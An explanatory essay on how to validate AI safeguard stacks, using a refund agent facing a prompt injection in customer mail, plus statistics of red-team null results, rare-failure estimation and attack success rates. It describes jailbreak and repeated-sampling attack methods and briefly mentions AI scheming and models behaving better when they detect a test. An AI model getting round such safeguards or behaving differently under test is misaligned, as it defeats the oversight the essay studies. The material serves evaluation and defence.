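# Testing Whether AI Safety Architectures Work: Red-Team Results and Production Data as Evidence

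## Constrained AI systems and the claims made for them

An AI safety architecture is an AI model together with the safeguards that a developer or operator puts around it. A safeguard is a component that blocks, limits or reports harmful behaviour, such as a filter on the text going into the model, a rule about which actions the model may take, or a ban on an abusive account. Engineers usually layer several safeguards so that an attack that gets past one still has to get past the next, a principle known as defence in depth. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers increasingly combine safety-trained models with input filters, output filters and other monitors, and attackers still succeed at a high rate. OpenAI's November 2026 overview, *Managing frontier AI risk*, describes a similar combination of model alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards, monitoring and a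 plan for incidents.

Whether a stack like this works depends on what its operator claims for it, and operators make claims of quite different kinds.

### One request, layer by layer

Suppose a shop runs an AI agent, a language model that can act through software tools as well as write text. The agent reads customers' mail and issues refunds. A filter screens the incoming text for planted instructions, and a human must approve any refund above £100. This design is ordinary. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* also uses a refund agent as an example, and OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* warns that an agent "may offer a refund it's not supposed to".

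An AI agent might receive an email that looks like a complaint about a broken £180 coffee machine but also contains a line telling the agent to pay at once. Security researchers call this a prompt injection, an attempt to redirect an agent by hiding instructions in material it reads.

The mail first goes to the input classifier, a program (often a small language model) that sorts text into categories such as safe and unsafe. OpenAI's guide combines classifiers with cruder rules, such as length limits and lists of banned terms, because a single guardrail is unlikely to give enough protection. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, part of the documentation for its agent-building software, describes two settings for when the check runs. The agent can wait until the check has finished, or it can start work while the check runs. Starting early saves time, but some of the work may already be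 under way when the check finds a problem. Waiting is safer for an agent that pays out money.

If the filter misses the planted line, the next obstacle is the model's own training. Developers train models to recognise and refuse harmful requests, and sometimes to ignore injected instructions. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* (2025), which covers a coding agent, lists both under "model-level mitigations", separately from safeguards in the product. Training makes a bad action less likely but does not rule it out. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help it is meant to refuse.

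Suppose the training also fails and the model calls the refund tool for £180. A permission rule written in ordinary code then compares the amount with the £100 limit, and the wording of the mail makes no difference to the result. Instead of making the payment, the software records an interruption, saves the state of the run and waits for a member of staff to approve or reject the refund. If nobody answers, the request should lapse. OpenAI gives that advice for cybersecurity agents, and it suits a refund desk equally well. All of this runs inside a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment that limits which files, networks and credentials the agent can reach. Otherwise, an agent able to run its own code might move money without calling the tool that carries the £100 rule.

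An output classifier checks what the system sends out, in this case the reply to the customer, which might contain someone else's address. Image generators have the same layer. OpenAI's safety documentation for ChatGPT Images 2.0 describes a monitor that checks each finished image before the user sees it and blocks those that break policy.

The remaining layers work after the event. Logs record what each component did, so staff can ban the sender's account and engineers can patch the filter to block the same trick next time. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025) argues that these slower measures prevent much of the harm when a small share of users sends most of the harmful requests. This argument applies only when no single failure is catastrophic. It covers a shop that can survive a few bad refunds while it finds the culprit, but not a system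 that might give out instructions for a biological weapon.

### Four kinds of claim

The shop's owner might say four things about this system, each of them open to a different kind of refutation.

| Kind of claim | For the refund agent | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | The system never pays a refund above £100 without human approval | One such payment |
| Rate | The filter stops at least 99% of planted instructions | A large, representative sample in which the filter clearly misses more than 1% |
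| Effort | A skilled attacker needs more than 40 hours to find a repeatable way past the filter | A skilled attacker who finds one sooner, under the agreed conditions |
| Usability | The filter blocks under 0.1% of honest mail | A count of honest mail in which the filter clearly blocks 0.1% or more |

The structural claim is the strictest of the four, since a single counterexample disproves it. It is also the only one an engineer could hope to establish by reading the design and checking that every route to a payment passes through the approval step. It is easy to miss a route. In OpenAI's software, input checks run only for the first agent in a chain, and output checks run only for the agent that writes the final answer. If the shop had put its £100 check in the output filter, the check would miss a refund issued by an earlier agent. OpenAI advises putting the check next to the tool that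 has the side effect.

The structural claim also needs careful wording, because it can be true even when its purpose is defeated. This happens if one £180 order receives two £90 refunds, or if a clerk approves everything.

A claim about a filter's miss rate allows for some failures, so one missed email doesn't refute it. A filter with a true miss rate of 1% could by chance miss 12 of 1,000 planted instructions, but 50 misses would refute a claim of 1%. A run with no misses supports only an upper limit on the miss rate, and that limit depends on the number of trials.

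The meaning of the shop's 99% depends on which attacks the filter was tested against. A filter may stop nearly everything on a public list of old attacks and do far worse against an adaptive attack, which is developed to beat that particular filter. Results also vary with the setting. *SafePro* (2026), a benchmark of unsafe tasks for agents that do professional work, reports that two leading safeguard models detected 50.5% and 10.9% of the unsafe instructions. Those tasks are not instructions planted in customer mail, so the figures don't refute the shop's 99%, but they are a good reason to ask where the shop got that number.

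The owner also needs an effort claim, because a filter's success rate against old attacks may not hold against a new one. Suppose an attacker sends 1,000 planted mails, each good for one refund, and the filter stops exactly 99%. Ten get through, and even if the model obeys all of them, the £100 rule caps the loss without human approval at £1,000. But if the attacker has found a repeatable way past the filter, all 1,000 get through and the cap is £100,000.

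An effort claim is therefore about how much work it takes to find the repeatable method. Its meaning depends mostly on the conditions, such as whether "a skilled attacker" is the typical one or the quickest of fifty, and how many emails the attacker may send before the shop closes the account. Wang and colleagues object to tests that give the attacker unlimited undisguised attempts, because a real operator would patch the system or ban the user. The effort required can also drop suddenly, since a method that took one person 60 hours to find may take the next person a minute to copy.

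The usability claim is needed because a filter that blocked all mail would satisfy the other three claims. It says that the shop must lose fewer than ten out of 10,000 honest letters. Testers can check this without an attacker by running ordinary mail through the filter, reading what it blocked, and judging which of those letters were honest.

### Red teaming and production monitoring

Evidence on these claims comes largely from red teaming and production monitoring. In red teaming, people or programs try to make a system fail under agreed conditions. Production monitoring is the systematic observation of a system as real users use it.

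Red teaming is much older than AI. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace it to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that by their account the Prussian army adopted in 1812. Blue pieces represented Prussia and red pieces the enemy. In the Cold War simulations that the RAND Corporation ran for the US government, red stood for the Soviet Union. The National Security Agency brought the method to computers in the 1980s, when independent evaluators played the attacker against classified systems. After the attacks of September 2001, the Pentagon set up formal red teams to challenge assumptions that planners shared and had stopped noticing. AI developers borrowed the term mostly from computer security. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and less than a year later the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time.

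The term "red teaming" is now used more loosely than it once was. Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), from the British communications regulator, uses it for attacking a model with prompts to see whether it produces harmful content. Majumdar and colleagues think this misses the point of the older practice, which examined a plan before anyone built it. The 2023 US executive order on AI mentioned red-teaming eight times and defined it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", which covers nearly any test. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) notes that there is no sharp line between automated red teaming and benchmarking, where testers put the same prepared prompts to every model. In a 2025 account of a workshop on AI testing, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found people using the term interchangeably with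 capability elicitation, which is testing to learn what a model can do.

A reader learns little from the statement alone that a company "red-teamed" its system. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, compared six exercises, including tests of models from Microsoft, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic and testing at DEF CON. Some ran for a single round and others for several. The testers varied from hand-picked experts to crowdworkers, conference visitors and other language models. Only three of the six exercises led to published examples of specific harmful outputs. Feffer and colleagues conclude that red teaming as a catch-all answer to regulators' worries "verges on security theater", though they grant that companies may use it well in private.

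Ofcom describes two simple forms of production monitoring: users report harmful output, or staff take a random sample of live responses at regular intervals. The refund shop could match every payment above £100 to an approval and have someone read a sample of the mail that the filter let through. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists post-release monitoring among the sources for its risk assessments. A red team knows which mails contain planted instructions because it wrote them, but it has to guess what real attackers will do. Monitoring covers the real attackers, though the shop doesn't know which mails are theirs. A false negative, meaning a harmful exchange that passes unmarked, looks like any other refund in the log.

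### Finding faults and validating a system

If a red team finds three ways to get money out of the refund agent, it has done its job, and the shop should close all three. The shop still doesn't know whether the filter stops 99% of planted instructions or 80%. Red teams look for faults, so they rightly go wherever the system looks weak. Validation starts from a stated claim and runs a test that could support or undermine it.

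CSET says that red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that there are none. People still tend to hear "we will red-team this model for safety" as a promise that the model will be safe afterwards. *From Battlefield to Boardroom* (2026), a proposal for red teaming company strategy, states the same limit for its own method, in which a finding "does not establish compliance, safety, or legality".

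Percentages from a red-team campaign deserve particular suspicion because they depend on which attacks the testers try. Wang and colleagues imagine a team that makes one brilliant attack, succeeds, stops and reports a failure rate of 100%. If it had also tried 99 attacks that failed, it would have reported 1% for the same model with the same weakness. Real campaigns have a milder version of this problem. In one exercise that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, testers under time pressure kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce, and neglected other areas.

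A red-team exercise can still yield evidence for validation if the organisers set a threat model (who might attack, with what resources and for what purpose) and a criterion for success beforehand, and record the time and access each tester had. Feffer and colleagues list questions along these lines, including whether the testers' resources realistically match the adversary's. CSET suggests attacking an unguarded version of the model alongside the guarded one. The unguarded version is a positive control, a system known to be unsafe, which shows whether the test can detect failure. If the testers fail to break either version, the exercise doesn't show whether the guard works.

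A red-team campaign tests some claims better than others. One unapproved £180 payment refutes the structural claim, however the team obtained it. Timed attempts by skilled people directly test the effort claim. Testing the rate claim requires a sample of attacks that resembles what the shop will face. Red teaming provides almost no evidence about the usability claim, because red teamers don't send honest mail.

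### Testing the model and testing the system

Much red teaming tests only the model. Wang and colleagues distinguish the model (the trained neural network) from the product (the application people use) and the system (which adds the monitoring, engineering staff, users and surroundings). They cite a survey of more than 200 safety evaluations, most of which tested models and ignored the context of deployment. CSET reports the same pattern and gives testers' limited time as a reason.

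Testing a model on its own can overstate or understate the risk of the system that uses it. A shop may lose very little even if its model obeys every planted instruction, because the £100 rule and the clerks limit the losses. But a model that refuses every harmful request in a chat window may become dangerous once somebody connects it to a payment tool. If the refund agent follows a link in a customer's mail, the text on that web page reaches the model without passing through the mail filter, and separate tests of the model and the filter would not reveal this gap.

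Testing only the complete system has a drawback too, because a strong safeguard can hide a weak one. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend also testing each safeguard separately. If the filter and the model's training catch and miss the same attacks, the second layer adds cost but may add no protection.

Readers cannot always tell which system a test result describes. *AI Safety* (2026) notes that an agent with its own guardrails may become one component of a larger system, which then needs its own assurance. Outside reviewers faced this uncertainty when they examined a safety case (a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use) from Google DeepMind. The company argued that its model lacked the ability to scheme, that is, to pursue hidden aims of its own. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports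 that the reviewers could not tell whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also its memory, tools and guardrails. They also could not find out which teams inside the company would use it, for what purposes, or under what oversight.

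## What a test with no failures can prove

The refund shop's owner claims that the mail filter stops at least 99% of planted instructions. Suppose a tester sends 300 emails containing planted instructions and the filter catches every one. This is a null result, a test that finds no failures, and it barely supports the owner's claim.

### The rule of three

If the filter's true miss rate is p, it catches any one planted mail with probability 1 − p. If the mails are independent, it catches n in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A filter that misses 2% would catch all 300 mails in only about one in 430 tests, so the tester can more or less rule out a miss rate that high. A filter that misses 1% would catch them all in 4.9% of tests. One that misses 0.1% would do so in 74% of tests, so a miss rate that low is still quite possible after a clean result.

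Statisticians usually set the upper limit on p at the failure rate that would give a clean run a 5% chance, so that (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out for doctors in 1983. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember it whenever someone reports a complication rate of zero. They gave the rule for samples above 30.

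For 300 trials with no failures, the limit is 1%. For the 520 requests in AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests, it is 0.58% (the exact formula gives 0.57%, or 1 in 174). For 100,000 trials it is 0.003%, or about 1 in 33,000. A service handling a million such requests a day could therefore fail 30 times a day and still be consistent with the test result.

The limit is the highest failure rate that still fits the result reasonably well, so it is a poor estimate of the actual rate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining several such limits compounds the pessimism, and that comparisons based on them can be incoherent. For example, if one filter misses nothing in 300 trials and another misses nothing in 3,000, their limits are 1% and 0.1%, but the first filter may well be the better one.

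### How much a clean result should change anyone's mind

Someone deciding whether to release a system also wants to know how much a clean test result should change their opinion. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures this with a likelihood ratio, which is the chance of a clean result if the system is dangerous divided by the chance of a clean result if it is acceptable. The odds that the system is dangerous after a clean result equal the odds before the test multiplied by this ratio.

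Kaur compares a system that fails at some rate p with one that fails half as often, because a 50% reduction is the improvement safety reports claim most often. If p is 1 in 1,000, the worse system has a 59% chance of getting through AdvBench's 520 prompts without a failure, and the better one has a 77% chance. Someone who thought a system was equally likely to be either one should, after seeing no failures, lower the chance that it is the worse one only slightly, from 50% to 44%.

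The same 520 prompts distinguish the two systems much better at p = 1 in 100, because failures this common would probably have shown up. The worse system now has a 0.5% chance of a clean run and the better one 7.4%. The ratio is 0.073, so a clean run lowers a 50% suspicion that the system is the worse one to about 7%.

Kaur solves for the sample size n that gives a desired ratio τ and gets n = ln τ / ln[(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)], or roughly −2 ln τ / p. For the same τ, testing for a failure that is ten times rarer therefore takes about ten times as many samples.

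| What a clean result should achieve | p = 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of the worse system | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Give a system with rate p less than a 5% chance of passing | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Cut the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

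The right row depends on the stakes. A regulator who starts from even odds and thinks an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as a needless delay needs the last row.

Kaur assumes that no one could feasibly run more than 100,000 independent trials. With that many trials, a benchmark with no failures cannot halve the odds if p is below about 1 in 72,000, and it cannot cut them tenfold if p is below about 1 in 22,000. For rarer failures, Kaur advises developers to seek another kind of evidence instead of bigger benchmarks. The largest of the eight existing benchmarks that Kaur examined has only 2,100 items.

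Showing that one system is safer than another is harder than setting an upper limit on one system's failure rate. A tester needs about 3,700 prompts per system to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. With 520 prompts per system, the chance is 23%.

Kaur also works out when a clean result carries more weight than a single failure in judging whether a system fails at a suspected rate or at half that rate. With 520 trials, the two results carry equal weight at a suspected rate of about 1 in 750. If the suspected rate is 1 in 100,000, a clean run is almost no evidence, while one failure doubles the odds that the system has the higher rate. At 1 in 100, a clean run cuts those odds about 14-fold and is the stronger evidence. A single failure also cuts them, about 7-fold, because a system that fails 1% of the time should fail about five times in 520 trials,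 and even one that fails 0.5% of the time should fail two or three times.

All these figures depend on the harm rate p and the comparison system, both of which the tester has to assume. Kaur says that published estimates of p for the leading models are sparse and calls the chosen values "defensible rather than authoritative". The estimates also depend on the scoring rule, since a stricter judge counts more failures. If the alternative to a 1% failure rate were a system that never fails, about 230 clean trials, half the number in the table, would cut the odds tenfold. If the alternative were only 10% better, the same cut would take about 2,300. I would therefore trust any particular entry much less than the broad pattern, which is that a few hundred prompts are useful when the harm rate is 1 in 100 and nearly useless when it is 1 in 10,000.

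### What counts as one trial

The formulas require independent trials, which benchmarks rarely provide. Benchmark prompts tend to come from a limited set of templates, so a system that resists one prompt will probably resist similar ones too. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between results within it. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. A benchmark of 520 such prompts then provides about as much information as 153 independent ones, and the rule of three gives a limit of about 2% instead of 0.58%.

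Sampling several answers to the same prompt causes a similar problem. Anthropic tested Claude 2 on 328 prompts, sampled five answers to each, and reported four cases in which an answer was more harmful than a reference refusal. Kaur calculates that between 0.33% and 3.09% of such prompts would produce a harmful answer. Nobody can calculate how often an individual answer, which is what a user receives, would be harmful, because Anthropic counted only the prompts that went wrong.

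An adaptive campaign is the extreme case. Suppose an expert attacks the refund agent a hundred times, adjusting each attempt based on the last. Kaur counts this as one trial. The attempts share one person's ideas, and if those ideas don't work against this filter, the hundred-and-first attempt probably won't either. A second trial begins when someone else starts from scratch, without seeing the first expert's notes. A hundred clean trials would put the limit at 3%, but one clean trial puts it at 95%, which is too high to be useful.

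### Why a null result needs a positive control

A single red-team campaign that fails to break a system can still be strong evidence that the system is safe, if the same team would almost certainly have broken an unsafe system and would rarely have broken a safe one.

If a red team that breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones fails to break the shop's agent, the likelihood ratio is 1/9, because an unsafe agent had a 10% chance of surviving and a safe one had a 90% chance. A 50% probability that the agent is unsafe then falls to 10%. If a second, independent campaign also fails, the ratio becomes 1/81. By Kaur's calculation, a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to match one such campaign when the suspected failure rate is 1 in 1,000.

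A less discriminating team might break 90% of unsafe systems and 85% of safe ones, perhaps because it counts trivial lapses as breaks. When this team fails, the ratio is 10% to 15%, or 2/3, and a 50% suspicion that the system is unsafe falls only to 40%. Five independent failures bring the ratio down to 0.13, which is still weaker evidence than one failure by the more discriminating team. This team's successes are also weak evidence, because a break multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by only 1.06, compared with nine for the other team. The success rate against unsafe systems doesn't distinguish the two teams, since it is 90% for both.

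These percentages are invented, and real ones are hard to get. To measure the 90%, a developer has to test the red team on positive controls. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build models that could serve as these controls but almost never report how often their testers break them.

One control isn't enough, either. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, a team would have to break 29 unsafe systems in a row to show with 95% confidence that it breaks at least 90% of them. Measuring the rate for safe systems is harder still, because it requires systems already known to be safe. The controls must also resemble the real target. If the target behaves better when it detects a test, the result would look stronger than it is.

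### The same limit in aircraft software

Engineers faced this problem decades before language models. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a flight system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. A system that just met this requirement would fail about once every ten billion hours, so testing one copy until it failed would take 1.14 million years on average. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

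One proposed shortcut was to predict a program's reliability from its repair history. Each time engineers fix a bug, the next failure becomes rarer, and a line fitted to the past failure rates predicts the rate after further fixes. In one program that Butler and Finelli studied, the failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. The fitted line predicted that the program would reach the required reliability after 23 fixes, but waiting for the 23rd bug to appear would take about 340,000 years.

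Another idea was redundancy, in which three teams write the same program separately and the aircraft follows the majority. If each version fails on one input in a million, independently of the others, two will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But engineers cannot confirm that independence by testing, because joint failures are too rare to observe. Butler and Finelli give an example in which each version fails once in 100,000 hours and joint failures occur once in ten million hours. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and engineers who then assumed independence would overstate the system's reliability about 300-fold. The assumption also fails in practice. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict.

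Layered AI safeguards have the same weakness. If the shop's filter misses 1% of planted instructions and its model follows 1%, only 1 in 10,000 gets past both, provided their failures are independent. If both fail on the same emails, 1 in 100 gets through.

According to *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), if all we know about a program is that it has run for a certain time without failing, there is a 50:50 chance that it will run for as long again. After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of a further million is about 0.1%. Greater confidence requires other evidence, such as the developers' track record, but that helps less than people hope. If ten out of ten past projects succeeded, the estimated probability that the next will succeed is 11/12, and adding a long failure-free test increases confidence only modestly.

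After each repair, a system needs another long run without failures to show that the fix didn't introduce a new fault. This is a problem for AI developers, who may patch a filter every time somebody finds a jailbreak.

*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) is a retrospective in which the same two researchers judged that their basic message still held. Faster computers had made much longer tests practical, but this moved the doubt to the test equipment and to the means of deciding whether an answer is correct. The researchers also said they had never proposed a fixed numerical limit, as some readers had supposed. How much a test can establish depends on the system and on the evidence available for it.

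### Estimating failures too rare to count

Language models have one advantage over flight software for testing. A model's answer to a given prompt varies between attempts, and a developer can often see how probable each answer was. Researchers have used these probabilities to estimate the rates of failures that would take too long to observe directly.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that a jailbreak that fails once may succeed on a later try. A prompt with a 1 in 1,000 chance of drawing out a harmful answer on each attempt has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 1,000 attempts. They measure the per-attempt chance for each test prompt, then fit a line to the ten most dangerous prompts to show how the danger of the worst prompt grows with the size of the set. Extending the line forecasts how dangerous the worst prompt would be in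 a set far too large to test.

They tested this on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, which is more dangerous than being too high. The method used 10 to 900 times fewer prompts, but part of that saving came from measuring, in most of the tests, only the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute. Checking for any useful answer took 100 to 500 samples per prompt.

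Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution and that attackers don't adapt. They expect the line to extend to billions of queries, but they checked it only for extensions of up to about a thousandfold, and the history of aircraft software is a reason for caution about going further. In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri (2026) also object that the line may reflect how harmful the prompts in a particular dataset are more than how the model behaves.

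In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) takes the simpler approach of asking the same question many times. Safety benchmarks typically sample one to three answers per prompt. Broadwater gave four models 90 prompts and compared the results from three answers per prompt with those from 100. With three answers, all four models scored well, between 0.77 and 0.99 out of 1. With 100, every model had fewer prompts on which it never failed, and differences between models became clearer. Gemma 3N gave harmful answers 5.4% of the time and GPT-OSS-20B 1.3% of the time. Gemma 3N still failed more often under wider definitions of failure, but the ratio between the two models' failure rates ranged from 2.5 to 11.

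Testing each prompt repeatedly requires more answers than an ordinary benchmark and provides evidence only about the tested prompts. It finds more failures partly because any prompt that sometimes fails is more likely to do so in 100 tries than in three. Broadwater found that estimates settled after 20 to 50 answers per prompt, which is enough to measure failure rates of several per cent. That is far too few for rare failures, as 50 clean answers only show that a prompt fails less than about 6% of the time. If answers to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.1, 9,000 answers to 90 prompts provide about as much information as single answers to 830 different prompts. Broadwater treats the answers as independent for convenience, warns that this may understate the uncertainty, and does not try to model an adversary.

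A third group of methods deliberately makes the model fail more often. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) studies importance sampling, in which researchers sample from the altered model and then give each failure less weight the more the alteration raised its probability. Pernice and Aranguri estimate that this is 10 to 20 times more efficient than plain sampling.

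Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, use the model's own safety training to decide how to alter it. They need one version of the model from before the training and one from after. The method then has three steps:

- **Amplify.** For each possible next word, they calculate how much the training changed its probability. They then push the model in the opposite direction, past its starting point, until failures become common.
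- **Locate.** They choose how hard to push by measuring how far the model's output has drifted overall. Nobody has to label any answers at this stage.
- **Estimate.** They label about 1,000 answers at the chosen setting and count the failures. The word probabilities in the failed answers reveal how fast the failure rate changes as the push weakens, and the researchers follow that slope back to the trained model in a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

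In the paper's main example, a small model called Qwen3-8B had learned to write code that compares secret values without leaking information through timing. At the chosen setting, 124 of 1,024 answers failed, and the trained model was 5.5 steps away. If each step toward the trained model divides the failure rate by five, the trained model fails about 1.7 times in 100,000. If the true divisor is six, it fails about 0.6 times in 100,000, so a modest error in the divisor changes the estimate almost threefold.

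Even so, 37 of the method's 41 estimates fell within a factor of three of direct counts. The failure rates went down to a few in 100,000, which can take hundreds of thousands of answers to measure directly. Of the other four estimates, one was five times too high and one was eight times too low. Importance sampling was more accurate on short pieces of code, but on one longer task its estimate was about 60 times too low, because the altered model hardly ever produced the kind of failure that the real model did.

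The savings require the word probabilities of both versions of the model, which a developer has but an outside auditor of a closed model usually lacks. They also require that the training shifted the failure in question and that the line stays roughly straight. Reichherzer and colleagues' evidence comes from one small model, short programs and fixed prompts. The method is a real advance for a developer checking whether training has made a known failure rarer, but it gives no information about prompts that nobody thought to include.

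### Attackers do not draw at random

The most serious objection to all of these methods is that an attacker searches for the worst input. Suppose that one phrasing in a million gets past the shop's filter. A tester who draws 100,000 phrasings at random has a 90% chance of seeing no failures, and would then correctly report a miss rate below 1 in 33,000. But an attacker who finds the phrasing that works can use it in every email.

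Kaur says that a test with no failures on one distribution of inputs sets no limit on failures under another, unless someone can justify a link between the two. Kaur compared two benchmarks with 9,089 real queries from chatbot users and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. Those users were mostly making ordinary requests, so the comparison doesn't show how much the benchmarks differ from real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that would show this.

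Wu and Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2025) starts from the same worry, that a change in inputs can make the worst behaviour much more likely. Testers could search for bad inputs themselves, but Jones and colleagues point out that the results can mislead. Testers may find a failure so unusual that no user would ever encounter it, or they may look in the wrong place and find nothing.

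Counting each campaign as one trial brings the search for a working attack into the statistics, but showing that the risk is low then takes thousands of campaigns. Suppose 30 independent expert campaigns all fail to break a system. The upper limit on the success rate of such a campaign is then about 10%. If the true rate were that high and 50 equally skilled attackers tried, the chance that at least one would succeed is over 99%. This is the worst case consistent with the test, and the real risk may be far lower. To bring that worst-case chance below 5%, the developer would need about 2,900 campaigns without a break, and would still have to assume that no attacker is better than the testers.

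## Laboratory attacks on single and layered safeguards

Most published figures about AI safeguards come from laboratory experiments in which one program attacks a system and another, the judge, decides whether each attack succeeded. The usual result is an attack success rate, the share of attempts the judge counts as successful. These experiments are cheap and other researchers can repeat them, but the rate depends on the attacker, the number of tries and the judge as well as on the safeguard.

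### The standard experiment

The tester starts with a list of harmful requests, such as the 100 in the public benchmark JailbreakBench. An attack procedure turns each request into one or more inputs meant to draw out a harmful answer. The tester sends these inputs to a system with the safeguard and to the same system without it, and a judge decides which answers count as harmful. The tester also sends harmless requests and counts the refusals.

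Experiments on agents follow the same plan. AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark for prompt injection, gives an agent 97 ordinary tasks in simulated settings such as a bank. The tester plants an instruction in something the agent will read, and the attack succeeds if the agent carries it out. The tester also counts the ordinary tasks that the agent no longer finishes once the safeguard is running, instead of counting wrongful refusals.

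Testing a safeguard requires a positive control, which is the same attack run on the undefended system. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten safeguards against prompt injection on several models. On one of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time with no safeguard, so even a safeguard that did nothing would have looked excellent on that model.

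### When two rates can be compared

Suppose the refund shop's filter has an attack success rate of 5% in a test, and the maker of a rival filter advertises 2%. The shop's owner wants to know whether the rival filter is better.

*Comparison requires valid measurement*, by Alexandra Chouldechova and colleagues, sets two conditions for comparing attack success rates. It treats each rate as an estimate of the probability that an attacker working under stated conditions achieves a harmful goal drawn from a stated population. The first condition, conceptual coherence, is that the two probabilities must be answers to the same question. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate must measure the probability it is meant to measure. A medical trial that compared three-year survival on an old drug with two-year survival on a new one would fail the first condition, however many patients it had.

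One published comparison of two attack methods on the model Llama 2 made much the same mistake. It reported success rates of 89% for the new method and 31% for an older one. The researchers collected 392 answers to each request for the new method and judged the one that looked most harmful, but they judged only a single answer for the older method.

If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. A 1% chance per try becomes 63% over 100 tries and 98% over 392. Many studies report the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded, rather than the share of attacks that succeeded, so a researcher can raise the rate just by trying each request more often.

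Sending a plain harmful request many times can work about as well as an elaborate attack. In a comparison of 17 attack methods, the best one had an 88% success rate against a Llama 2 model, and most of the others stayed below 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same model the same requests with no attack, 50 times each, at a setting that makes answers vary widely. For 83% of the requests, their judge counted at least one answer as harmful. They used a different judge from the earlier comparison, so the two rates are not strictly comparable, but an attack that needs 50 tries should at least do better than sending the plain request 50 times.

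Nguyen, Menon and colleagues found a similar effect at ordinary settings in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026). Llama 2 gave no harmful answers when they sent it 50 plain requests once each. When they sent each request 100 times, a language model acting as judge rated at least one answer harmful for half of the requests. One of the researchers, reading the answers informally, put the figure at 42%.

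The formula for repeated tries is only a first approximation, because attacks succeed much less often on some requests than on others. Suppose one request in ten succeeds on 10% of tries and the other nine never succeed. The average is still 1% per try, but after 100 tries the attacker has succeeded on about 10% of the requests, not the 63% given by the formula.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model this spread with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. In their model, the share of requests that have resisted all N tries shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−α), where α is small when many requests are very hard. If an attacker has succeeded on 60% of requests after 100 tries at each and α is 0.4, the forecast for 1,000 tries is 1 − 0.4 × (100/1,000)^0.4, or 84%.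 If all requests were equally hard, the forecast would be over 99.9%. In their experiments, forecasts for 1,000 tries based on the first 100 were off by an average of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method.

The ranking of attack methods can change with the number of tries, because their success rates rise at different speeds. Feng and colleagues found that one method was behind another after a single try against GPT-4.1-mini but ahead by the fifteenth. When Nguyen and colleagues limited two methods to five answers per request, one method's success rate fell from 64% to 16%, while the other's rose from 32% to 66%. The limit also changed how the first method searched, which may explain part of the reversal.

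The shop's owner therefore needs to ask how many tries per request were used to measure the 5% and the 2%. If the 5% comes from 100 tries and the 2% from one, the rival filter may well be worse.

### Bad requests and bad judges

An experiment can be invalid from the start if its "harmful" requests are not harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one of the 160 requests used in the 17-method comparison asked for tips on using adult dating apps. They also examined the ten requests about political activity, which were supposed to break OpenAI's usage policy. Answering would clearly have broken the policy for one request and clearly not for two, while the other seven were borderline. A system that sensibly answers such requests gets a worse safety score than one that refuses them.

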